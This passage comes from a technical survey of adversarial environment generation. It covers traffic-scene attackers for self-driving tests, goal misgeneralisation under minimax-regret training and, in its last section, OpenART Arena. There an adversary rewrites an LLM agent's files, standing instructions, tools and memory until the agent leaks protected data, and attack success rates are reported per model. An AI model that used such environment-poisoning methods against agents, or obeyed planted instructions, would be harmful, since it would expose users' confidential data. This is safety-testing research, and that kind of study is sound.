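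The paper mentions two features that reduce the danger. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and the one for Humanoid also gives higher estimates for poses unlike any in its records. The paper also suggests running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random tests alone.

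Another safeguard is to mix some ordinary random starts into the test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to cap the weights. If 10% of the starts are random, no weight can be above 10. In the example, a failure from an unrecognised start would then distort the estimate less, but it would still appear only once in about 200,000 episodes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) also uses a mixture to test a controller for the four-legged Go2 robot. The controller fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to collect 100 failures.

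A search for failures can keep finding the same weakness. INDAGO's genetic algorithm found 42 driving failures, but in most of them the car behaved in much the same way. Hill climbing found only 11, spread fairly evenly over the different kinds. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) therefore scores each starting position on both its predicted risk and how much it differs from those already selected. This method found up to 83% more distinct failures than INDAGO in driving and up to 40% more in parking, but the humanoid remained difficult. Not every measure of novelty helps. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) confirmed that MDPFuzz, another testing tool, finds faults, but advises against using the part that steers it towards unfamiliar behaviour.

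Xu and colleagues built a different predictor, DreamTest, which learns from every step of the training episodes and simulates a new episode before estimating its risk. In 50 tests, its best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking (compared with 11.2 for the best competing methods), 21.5 for the humanoid (compared with 17.6) and 12.2 in driving (compared with 6.8). The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues use DreamTest's scores only to rank starting positions, not to estimate failure rates.

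DreamTest was less accurate on some starts outside the range of the training data. Given one start that leads to failure and one that doesn't, it gave the failing start the higher score 82% of the time on ordinary parking tasks, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 63% when the car had to park in spaces that had never been its target in training. On unusually winding roads, accuracy fell from 83% to 75%, and there was almost no drop when the car began outside its usual starting area.

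## Dangerous traffic scenes used for tests and for training

Biagiola and Tonella finished their search for failures before they used any of them as training levels. In research on self-driving cars, the same generator often produces scenes for both testing and training. It starts from traffic recorded on real roads, unlike the hand-built pedestrian crossing of Koren and colleagues, and changes the path of one other vehicle to endanger the self-driving car. Researchers can then use the altered scenes to count how often a finished driving program crashes, or to train one.

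### How CAT alters a recorded scene

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, used 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training. Each scene lasts nine seconds. CAT keeps the first second as recorded and then gives one vehicle, the opponent, a new path for the other eight. Its loop has five steps:

1. CAT picks a recorded scene at random.
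2. A motion predictor, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, proposes 32 paths for the opponent and gives each a probability.
3. CAT compares each path with the car's last five runs in the same scene and calculates a score.
4. The simulator plays the scene with the highest-scoring path, and the driver learns from the result by ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. CAT adds the new run to its record of the car's behaviour, replacing the oldest.

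The score of a path is

P(path) × sum over the recent runs of [P(run) × 0.99ᵏ]

Here k is the time step at which the two vehicles would first overlap. A run without an overlap adds nothing. P(run) is the probability of the car's actions under its policy. In this invented example, the five runs have equal weights of 0.2.

| Opponent's path | Probability | Runs it would hit | First overlap | Score |
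|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.50 | 0 of 5 | – | 0 |
| Cuts in ahead of the car | 0.10 | 3 of 5 | Step 40 | 0.040 |
| Swerves across two lanes | 0.02 | 5 of 5 | Step 20 | 0.016 |

CAT chooses the cut-in because it is five times as likely as the swerve. But if the cut-in missed the car in all five runs, CAT would choose the swerve, even if the swerve's probability were one in a million. CAT uses probability to help rank collisions, but it puts any collision above a path without one. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, criticise CAT and similar methods for producing vehicles that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns to reach the car.

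CAT took about 3 seconds to alter a scene, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE, an earlier method. Both made a trained driver crash in about two thirds of scenes. This difference in speed matters little for testing on 100 scenes, but it matters more for training, which needs thousands of new ones.

### Training against CAT

Zhang and colleagues trained drivers on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100, first as recorded and then with CAT altering the traffic against each driver. They compared CAT with training on recorded traffic alone, against opponents that followed a hand-written rule for attacking the car, and on CAT scenes generated once, before training began.

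| Training scenes | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT scenes | Route completed, CAT scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20% | 73% | 43% | 63% |
| Rule-based attacks | 16% | 62% | 30% | 57% |
| CAT, generated in advance | 17% | 69% | 37% | 63% |
| CAT, generated during training | 13% | 72% | 28% | 68% |

Training with the full loop reduced crashes by about a third in both tests, with almost no loss of progress in recorded traffic. The scenes generated in advance helped less. Their opponents aimed at the path of the recorded human driver, which the learning driver didn't necessarily follow. Drivers trained against rule-based attacks became too cautious. They crashed less often than drivers trained on recorded traffic but also covered less of the route.

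### SAGE and the balance between danger and realism

Nie and colleagues want a tester to be able to ask for extreme scenes and a developer for milder ones from the same generator. Their method, SAGE, starts from the same motion predictor as CAT and scores each path by

w × danger − (1 − w) × implausibility

SAGE gives a collision up to 10 points for danger, with more points for earlier collisions, and a near miss up to 1. The implausibility penalty grows with hard acceleration, sharp turns and spinning at low speed. SAGE ranks any path that leaves the road or hits a bystander's vehicle below every path that does neither, whatever their scores. If it only subtracted points for these violations, a path that went through a building could still rank highly by causing a dangerous enough crash.

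For each training scene, the predictor proposes 32 paths, and SAGE pairs better paths with worse ones. It then uses a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training, to make the better path in each pair more likely. Nie and colleagues train two networks this way, one with w = 0.9, which favours danger, and one with w = 0.1, which favours realism.

To set the balance at test time, SAGE averages the two networks' weights:

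θ(λ) = (1 − λ) × θ_real + λ × θ_adv

If a weight is 0.2 in the realistic network and 0.6 in the dangerous one, λ = 0.25 gives 0.3. The mixed network generates paths, and SAGE selects the one that scores best for the user's chosen balance of realism and danger. Changing the balance requires no further training.

Averaging two neural networks doesn't always produce one that behaves sensibly. Nie and colleagues argue that it does here because both networks started from the same predictor and stayed close to it. They prove a limit on how much averaging can reduce the reward, but the proof assumes that the reward is smooth and dome-shaped around the two networks. Their measurements are better evidence. The table shows how often each generator caused a crash, first with a car that replays its recorded path and then with a trained driver that can react. The penalties (lower is better) come from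 the tests with the replayed car.

| Generator | Crashes, replayed car | Crashes, trained driver | Implausible behaviour | Line crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 66% | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| CAT | 95% | 30% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| SAGE, danger weight 0 | 16% | 11% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| SAGE, danger weight 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SAGE, danger weight 1 | 76% | 28% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

At its most dangerous setting, SAGE made the trained driver crash nearly as often as CAT did, while driving much more plausibly. The danger setting also adjusts behavior smoothly, although a setting of 0.5 is not equivalent to training a network with equal weights. Such a network caused crashes in 58% of scenes with the replayed car, compared with 50% for the mixture. When Nie and colleagues removed the road-layout rule, the line-crossing penalty rose to 11.7 and the crash rate fell to 66%, so the opponent broke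 more road rules without becoming more dangerous.

The realism results partly reflect the choice of measure, since SAGE learned to avoid the faults that the penalties count. CAT's scenes matched the speeds in recorded traffic slightly better than SAGE's did. *SEAL* (2024) describes a generator built from learned driving skills. It reports a 35.3% improvement in realism and attributes the better performance of drivers trained with the generator to that improvement. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, however, SEAL had a line-crossing penalty of 11.6, higher than CAT's.

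### Raising the danger on a schedule

SAGE makes dangerous scenes more frequent and more intense as it trains a driver. The share of episodes with an adversarial opponent rises from 10% at the start to 90% by the halfway point, and the danger weight rises from 0.5 to 1 over the course of training. This schedule is meant to avoid overwhelming the driver early on and to keep it from forgetting how to handle normal traffic.

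Each opponent targets the driver's most recent runs, but the schedule depends only on the number of training steps. A driver that learns slowly therefore faces the same increase as one that learns quickly. Nie and colleagues suggest a schedule based on learning progress as future work.

### Letting estimated regret choose the traffic

In *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024) tried a curriculum that responds to the driver's results. They built scenes in the simulator CARLA from a few parameters instead of altering recordings. The parameters set whether the car must go straight, left or right at an intersection, how many other vehicles there are, their target speed, whether they keep a safe distance and whether they obey traffic lights.

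The experiments compared random scenes, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), and a combination of PLR with a learned generator. The generator is a standard optimisation program that proposes parameters for a scene and is scored by the MaxMC estimate of regret on that scene.

Over 150,000 steps and three runs per method, PLR and random scenes had similar training curves for return and route completion. The combination's curves rose higher, at least partly because its scenes became easier. They shifted towards straight crossings with fewer and safer vehicles, while the random scenes kept the same mix. On 12 separate test scenes, all three methods did about equally well early on, but performance later fell more with random scenes than with PLR or the combination. The learned generator adapted the traffic faster than replay alone, but its higher training scores are not evidence that it trained a better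 driver.

The generator probably shifted to easier traffic because MaxMC estimates regret by comparing the driver only with its own best result so far. A left turn through heavy traffic that the driver has never completed therefore gets a lower score than an empty crossing that it completes only sometimes. Easy traffic may well have suited a beginner, but the runs were too short to show whether the generator would return to harder traffic as the driver improved.

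### Ordinary traffic and unfamiliar generators

A driver trained on generated dangerous scenes might learn to avoid only the kinds of collisions that one generator produces. Nie and colleagues therefore tested each driver in ordinary recorded traffic and on scenes from three generators. Each table cell gives the collision rate, then the share of the route completed.

| Training scenes | Recorded traffic | SAGE scenes | CAT scenes | Rule-based scenes |
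|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23%, 72% | 44%, 62% | 45%, 67% | 46%, 64% |
| Rule-based attacks | 13%, 63% | 33%, 50% | 35%, 57% | 29%, 56% |
| CAT | 18%, 67% | 37%, 58% | 30%, 66% | 39%, 63% |
| SAGE | 16%, 77% | 31%, 69% | 31%, 68% | 33%, 66% |

All three kinds of adversarial training reduced collisions in ordinary traffic and on scenes from unfamiliar generators. On each generator's scenes, the drivers trained with that generator did best, although SAGE's drivers were within the margin of error of CAT's on CAT scenes. Rule-based training gave the lowest collision rate in ordinary traffic, but its drivers were about a third slower than drivers trained on recorded traffic alone. Only SAGE's drivers improved on both collision rate and speed. None of the ablations removed the training schedule, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the scenes and how much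 from introducing them gradually.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) repeated this kind of test with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five runs of each. Its generator, ADV-0, keeps learning during training and minimises the driver's whole return instead of only causing collisions. It might, for example, make the car stall at an intersection. Its ideal choice of path follows

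probability of a path ∝ P(path) × exp(−driver's return / τ)

The temperature τ also controls the balance. When τ is close to zero, the generator always chooses the worst path it can find, which seems to overwhelm the driver. When τ is 5, the scenes become nearly random. A τ of 0.1 worked best. The table shows collision rates.

| Training scenes | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 scenes | CAT scenes | SAGE scenes | Heuristic attacks |
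|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 21% | 37% | 37% | 34% | 31% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20% | 33% | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| CAT | 18% | 33% | 31% | 31% | 26% |
| ADV-0 | 16% | 29% | 27% | 26% | 22% |

ADV-0's drivers did best in every column, including on scenes from the three generators they had not trained on. In all three studies, CAT's drivers had collision rates in ordinary traffic two to seven percentage points lower than drivers trained on recordings. But they completed about the same share of the route as those drivers in the original CAT study, a smaller share in the SAGE study and a larger share in the ADV-0 study.

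The scenes in these tests were unfamiliar to the drivers only in limited ways. All three studies used Waymo recordings in the same simulator, MetaDrive, and CAT and SAGE share a motion predictor. A harder test used recorded scenes that already contained dangerous moments or rare behaviour, so the danger did not come from a generator. When the surrounding traffic could react, drivers trained on ordinary recordings had near misses in 90% of these scenes, CAT's drivers in 83% and ADV-0's in 63%. ADV-0's drivers also kept a larger average safety margin, so their lower near-miss rate was not simply the result of near misses becoming collisions.

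The same paper gives a theoretical guarantee that the driver's return on real roads will be at least its return in generated traffic minus a penalty, which grows with the generator's distance from its original predictor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an average divergence of only 0.01, the penalty is about 14 times the highest return the driver could expect, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

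Tests can also show what a driver needs to practise. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) ran the same generator against three drivers. Two of them each failed in 51% of cases, but one of these was hit mainly from the side, which suggests that it kept too rigidly to its lane when another vehicle cut in. Further training on generated scenes improved this driver's performance on separate test scenes and against stronger attacks. This is evidence that the improvement transfers to new scenes, but it doesn't show whether it transfers to a new generator.

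### Collisions that no driver could avoid

Even an opponent that behaves realistically can cause a crash that the car can't avoid, for example by hitting it from behind out of a blind spot. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that a driver learns little about avoiding accidents from such scenes and may become too cautious.

AlignADV has a rule-based expert drive through each generated scene. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of the route. The generator then learns to prefer solvable scenes through direct preference optimisation. A second network predicts the current driver's chance of success on each scene, and training favours the scenes where that chance is lowest. Unlike a teacher that uses learnability, AlignADV gives the most weight to scenes on which the driver never succeeds, so it depends heavily on the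 solvability check.

The check is imperfect because the expert has access to the other vehicles' future paths. It may brake for a danger that the car's sensors could not yet detect, and such a scene can be solved only with information the driver doesn't have. Beukman and colleagues showed this problem with their T-shaped mazes. Mei and colleagues still report fewer collisions and better route completion in both normal and adversarial traffic, with up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared against.

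*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains an adversary to produce crashes for which a tester can assign responsibility. Without retraining, the adversary remained effective against other driving programs and on recordings from highways and roundabouts, although responsibility was harder to assign at roundabouts.

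## Cheese in the corner: using regret to expose a wrongly learned goal

The traffic generators search for scenes in which a car drives badly. An agent can also fail by skilfully pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Regret can help expose this, because an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing still gets a much lower return than the best possible policy.

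### A skilful agent with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" had produced the same behaviour in every training maze, and so had earned the same reward. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, one that leads to the right behaviour in most training levels but not in some new ones.

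The agent could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes. Langosco and colleagues distinguish its failure from a capability failure, in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. An agent that gets stuck behind walls needs more practice, but more practice with the cheese in the corner would only teach the corner-seeking agent to reach the corner faster.

The reward was also correctly specified, because the agent received it only for reaching the cheese. Google DeepMind (2022) therefore distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward.

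Chance can affect which goal an agent learns. In another of the original experiments, agents learned to find an object with a certain colour and shape, then had to choose between an object of that colour and one of that shape. They tended to choose by colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this with the first agent trained but, after training over 1,000 agents, found that changing only the random seed could change the preference. A single agent can also be inconsistent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that one of the original maze agents went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

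### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied which training methods can rule out a proxy goal. They divide levels into two main kinds:

- A level does not separate the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level separates the goals by C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return more than C below the best possible.

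The table applies these definitions to their version of the maze, where the agent is a mouse and the cheese is usually in the top left corner.

| Position of the cheese | Does the level separate the goals? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In the corner | No | The shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese |
| Elsewhere, with cheese and corner both reachable | Yes | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
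| Elsewhere and reachable, with the corner sealed off | Yes | No policy can reach the corner, so even one that avoids the cheese is optimal for the proxy goal |
| Elsewhere and sealed off | No | Every policy gets a true return of 0 |

The second definition requires only that some corner-seeking policy does badly, so a particular mouse may still run into the cheese on its way to the corner. The level then gives that mouse no reason to change. The constant C sets how large the loss must be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues left "low reward" without a formal definition.

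The danger comes from a shift between training and deployment. The proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour in a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels. The worst case is when α is near 0, so training hardly ever penalises the proxy goal, and β is near 1, so pursuing the proxy nearly always matters in deployment.

### The two theorems

The first theorem is about training for the highest average return on a fixed distribution of levels, as in domain randomisation. Such training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow a shortfall of ε. Let V(π, train) be the average true return of policy π on the training levels and V*(train) the best possible average, with returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and for which

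V(π, train) ≥ V*(train) − ε

V(π, deployment) < V*(deployment) − βC

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. This policy loses nothing on levels that don't separate the goals and at most 1 on levels that do, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the allowed shortfall. In deployment, it loses more than C on a fraction β of the levels.

The second theorem is about minimax regret. If the largest regret of π is within ε of the lowest achievable value, then

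V(π, deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − ε

for every distribution of levels that the environment allows. This proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. One policy can then be optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable value of the largest regret is 0. The regret of π is therefore at most ε on each level, and so is its average over any mixture of levels.

Suppose 0.1% of training levels distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. A mouse that ignores the cheese and stays in the corner loses at most 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 in average return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum could produce this mouse. In a level where the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse and off its route to the corner, the best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, using the experiments' discount factor of 0.999. The mouse gets 0, so its regret is about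 0.98. If all the levels in deployment were like this one, it would lose about 0.98 on average. A regret-maximising teacher would propose such levels until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

Both theorems use the symbol ε, but the second sets a much stricter standard. An average shortfall of 0.001 allows complete failure on one level in a thousand, while a maximum regret of 0.001 allows no serious failure on any level. The first theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal, but not that training is likely to find it. The second doesn't show that training can meet its standard.

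Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. Any policy that comes within ε of the best return under every possible distribution must have a largest regret within ε of the minimum. A developer who wants protection against every shift therefore needs a policy whose largest regret is close to the minimum, whatever method produces it.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't tell levels apart. In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, no policy can lower the largest regret below 1. If the environment includes those mazes, a mouse that guesses in them and has a regret of 0.98 elsewhere still satisfies minimax regret, so it can keep ignoring the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose own experiments let the agent see the whole maze, suggest a refinement for such environments like the staged training of Beukman and colleagues.

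### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three worlds on a 13-by-13 grid with random walls. Each world had one generator whose levels mostly don't separate the goals and another whose levels mostly do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed the two in training, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0 and 100%. They tested the trained agents on 256 levels from the separating generator. The last column gives the approximate share of separating levels that random training needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

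| World | Usual training levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed independently | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, it makes sense to collect them all. But when there are 10 keys and only 3 chests, a mouse that values keys for their own sake makes long detours for keys it can't use.

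The study compared training on random levels with Robust PLR, which replays stored high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls or the mouse's starting position, but could not move the cheese off the corner or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests. It could therefore vary a separating level but not turn an ordinary level into one.

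Each of these two teachers used either estimated or exact regret. The estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved on a level minus its current average return on that level. For exact regret, a program calculated the best possible return by finding the shortest route in the cheese worlds and by checking 21,600 orders of collection for each level in Keys and Chests.

### What regret changed

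In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method avoided goal misgeneralisation when 1% of the levels separated the goals, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every share of such levels (α) above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. Robust PLR with estimated regret was the least robust overall.

The teachers improved results by making the rare levels common in training. At an α of 0.1%, fewer than one in four random batches of 256 levels contain a level from the separating generator. Random training uses that level only once. Robust PLR can store it and replay it while the mouse's regret on it remains high, and ACCEL can also fill the buffer with variations of it. In all but one case, discussed below, the regret-based teachers proposed separating levels more often than random sampling did.

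Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how often the agents reached the corner or the dish, to check that low scores came from the wrong goal rather than a lack of skill. Agents that missed the cheese on separating levels tended to reach the corner or the dish instead, and they still did well on ordinary levels. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding agents carried more keys.

Longer training on random levels helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with an α of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With fewer separating levels, even 1,500 million steps of random training didn't match most regret-based methods at 200 million. The regret-based methods took about 80 minutes for 200 million steps, compared with 40 for random training, because they also play levels just to score them. But 1,500 million steps of random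 training take about five hours at the 40-minute rate.

A teacher that minimised return did not help. For most values of α, about 80% of the Cheese in the Corner mazes in its buffer had no route to the cheese. Agents trained on these levels did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

The way observations were encoded in Cheese on a Dish made goal misgeneralisation more likely. The agent's observation contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which encouraged it to follow the dish. With a single copy of each, all the methods, including random training, were fairly robust even when separating levels were rare, so the 1% threshold for random training depends on this encoding. The extra copies affected the regret-based methods much less.

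Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze and the mouse's starting position fixed, and moved the cheese to each of 122 free tiles. Agents trained by the more advanced methods reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still missed it in particular places. The maps of these results show only one agent for each training setting, so they can't show how common each failure is. A high average return can hide such failures, so a developer would still need to search for the positions where they occur.

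### When estimated regret points the wrong way

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training in Keys and Chests. Neither method using estimated regret raised the share of separating levels there the way it did in the other worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate, which depends on the agent sometimes doing well by chance. With only three chests in the maze, the agent rarely opens them all by accident.

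An invented example shows the effect.

| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Current average | Estimated regret | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The teacher should propose the second level, but the regret estimate ranks the first one higher. ACCEL then makes copies of the wrong level, which may be why it did even worse than Robust PLR. ACCEL solved the problem when given exact regret, so the regret estimate was at fault rather than the editing.

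*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* also finds that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels. It proposes another estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, which did better in the paper's own experiments. Keys and Chests would be a useful test of it, because a wrong estimate there can reinforce a wrong goal as well as slow learning.

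### Levels that the teacher can't reach

When α is zero, Robust PLR has no separating levels to store and the main version of ACCEL never creates one through its edits, so neither can help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere, or switch between scarce keys and scarce chests. It filled the buffer with separating levels even when α was zero, with both exact and estimated regret, and prevented goal misgeneralisation.

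In these small worlds, a developer who can write such an edit could instead place the cheese at random from the start. Random training would then work too, as it did with the separating generator alone. Regret is more useful when the environment allows separating levels but nobody knows which ones they are. The developer doesn't have to identify the proxy goal in advance, but must make the relevant feature a free parameter. If the position of the cheese is fixed, no arrangement of walls will reveal that the mouse is going to the corner.

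In an intermediate test, the training levels placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner. Agents trained on random levels earned low returns when the cheese could later be anywhere, whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods trained more often on the levels within the square that distinguish the intended goal from the wrongly learned one, and they did better in some cases. A few such levels can therefore help beyond the region they cover, but not reliably.

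For cases where no separating level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a different approach: having the agent detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

### Rewards in rare levels

The method also assumes that the reward is correct on levels that separate the cheese from the corner. Suppose a developer writes code that rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, because the cheese has always been there in tests. A mouse that goes straight to the corner then has zero measured regret on every level, so the teacher gets no signal to move the cheese. If the mouse went to the cheese instead, the teacher would propose levels where doing so earned no reward, and training would push the mouse towards the corner.

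This mistake is easy to miss because the wrong reward agrees with the right one on nearly every training level. The scoring code for SPADE's invoice tasks sometimes did not check the account, a similar fault that regret would not reveal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal there as uncertain and still encourage safe behaviour.

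### Better skills in the service of a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning by Ngo and colleagues that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse. A mouse that navigates better will reach the wrong place in more mazes. If the cheese is in the corner of every unfamiliar maze, success in those mazes is not enough to show that a curriculum is safe.

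They are hopeful that minimax regret will work better as AI systems improve, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or building rare high-regret levels. The results for exact regret support this. But in Keys and Chests, the more flexible teacher did worse when its score was wrong, so a more capable adversary will help only if its estimates of regret also improve.

No one appears to have independently replicated the regret experiments yet. Related work suggests that the order and length of training matter. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top left region,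 passing through the cheese where it could. It learned to go directly to the cheese only later. Even with many levels that separated the cheese from the corner, stopping training early would have produced an agent that headed for the corner.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find coloured shapes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects to see which they preferred. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. These results give a reason to introduce levels that separate the cheese from the corner early in training, before the agent has learned to rely on the corner,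 although the study did not use a regret-maximising teacher.

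## Generated environments for safety tests of language-model agents

Regret can reveal mistakes that lose reward, such as a mouse going to the wrong corner. But an office assistant built on a language model may complete its task and earn the full reward while also publishing a confidential file. Testers therefore need a separate definition of unsafe conduct, and situations that give the agent an opportunity for it.

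A single prompt rarely gives an agent the opportunity to make mistakes that develop over many steps. An agent that uses tools reads files, calls outside services and saves its own work, and each action can change the situations it faces later. Suppose an agent copies some rows from a confidential spreadsheet into a private draft, and forty steps later attaches the draft to a public report. Each step looks reasonable on its own, and a test that ended after the first few steps would not reveal the leak.

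### A task, an environment and a hidden contract

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenART Arena*, built 10,513 test situations, which they call scenarios, in 50 fields of work. Each scenario has three main parts:

- a harmless task, such as compiling a weekly report on changes to a cloud platform
- an executable environment, with files, tools and simulated services
- a hidden safety contract, which lists the protected files and some exact strings of text from them

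The agent violates the contract if any of those strings appear in a public output, such as an upload folder. The task doesn't mention the protected files or forbid anything, so the agent must infer from the files what it shouldn't publish.

A language model called the planner writes the scenarios, drawing on a collection of almost 590,000 tools, written procedures and connections to services. It lays out a safe workflow in which each step uses only inputs that are available at the start or produced by earlier steps. Like the tool calls that SENTINEL's Proposer carries out in advance, this workflow is evidence that the task is possible, but the agent may do the task another way.

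The planner also writes the code that checks the contract. OpenART accepts a scenario only if this code gives the right verdict in four cases: the task done safely, the task left undone without a leak, a leak alone, and a leak alongside a completed task. In a human audit, 99.3% of the sampled checkers were correct.

These contracts cover only leaks, so an agent would pass even if it deleted a database or paid from the wrong account, as in SPADE's faulty invoice tasks. A check for exact strings can also miss a secret that the agent reveals in its own words.

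### Changing the environment between attempts

OpenART gives the agent the same task several times and changes the environment in between. The adversary is a search program called EMHA (Evolutionary Markov Hypergraph Attack). Each round has four steps:

1. EMHA reads the parts of the environment it has access to, along with its records of earlier rounds, and proposes changes.
2. An adapter discards any change outside the permitted places.
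3. The agent, which nobody has modified, attempts the task.
4. The contract's code scores the attempt, and EMHA stores the result.

EMHA may change eight kinds of state, including workspace files, standing instructions, tools and the agent's memory. It may not change the task or the contract, because it could then raise its score by asking for the secret outright or by redefining what counts as a leak, and testers would learn nothing about the agent.

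Some changes matter only after others, so EMHA plans them as a path of steps, each of which requires certain conditions and creates new ones. It keeps a value Q for each step and chooses among the available steps with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a higher τ makes the choice more random. After each round, it updates the steps on the path:

Q ← (1 − α)Q + α(r + γV)

Here r is the step's share of any improvement on the best score so far, V is the value of the conditions that the step leads to, α is the learning rate and γ is a discount factor. A round that only matches the best score so far gives r = 0. EMHA also keeps the best example of each kind of attack and reuses parts of it in new attacks.

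### Leaks in 75 combinations of agent and model

Chen and colleagues tested 15 agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, each with five language models. They counted an attack as successful only if both the contract's code and a judge model, GLM-5.2, confirmed it. Across all 75 combinations, 85.0% of attacks succeeded. The table shows averages over the 15 agent programs.

| Language model | Tasks completed before any attack | Successful attacks |
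|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 80.8% | 94.6% |

These figures don't estimate how often the agents leak data in ordinary work, because EMHA gets repeated attempts and its objective, unlike the reward in adaptive stress testing, has no term for how likely an environment is.

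Attack success also depends on the program around the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, the attack success rate ranged from 38.2% for the agent Aider to 65.4% for Copilot CLI and Kilo. Aider also completed the fewest tasks, and an agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to leak anything. After accounting for the model and the completion rate, the choice of agent program explained a further 7.6% of the variation in attack success. The comparison is slightly uneven because EMHA could change seven kinds of state for some agents and only five for others.

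With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacks that changed only the standing instructions succeeded 81.6% of the time, and attacks that changed only workspace files succeeded 92.5% of the time. Changing everything together raised the success rate to 94.7%, so coordination added little. Task complexity made a bigger difference. With GPT-5.5, the full method's advantage over changing instructions alone was about 2 percentage points on the simplest scenarios and over 17 on those with the most tool calls.

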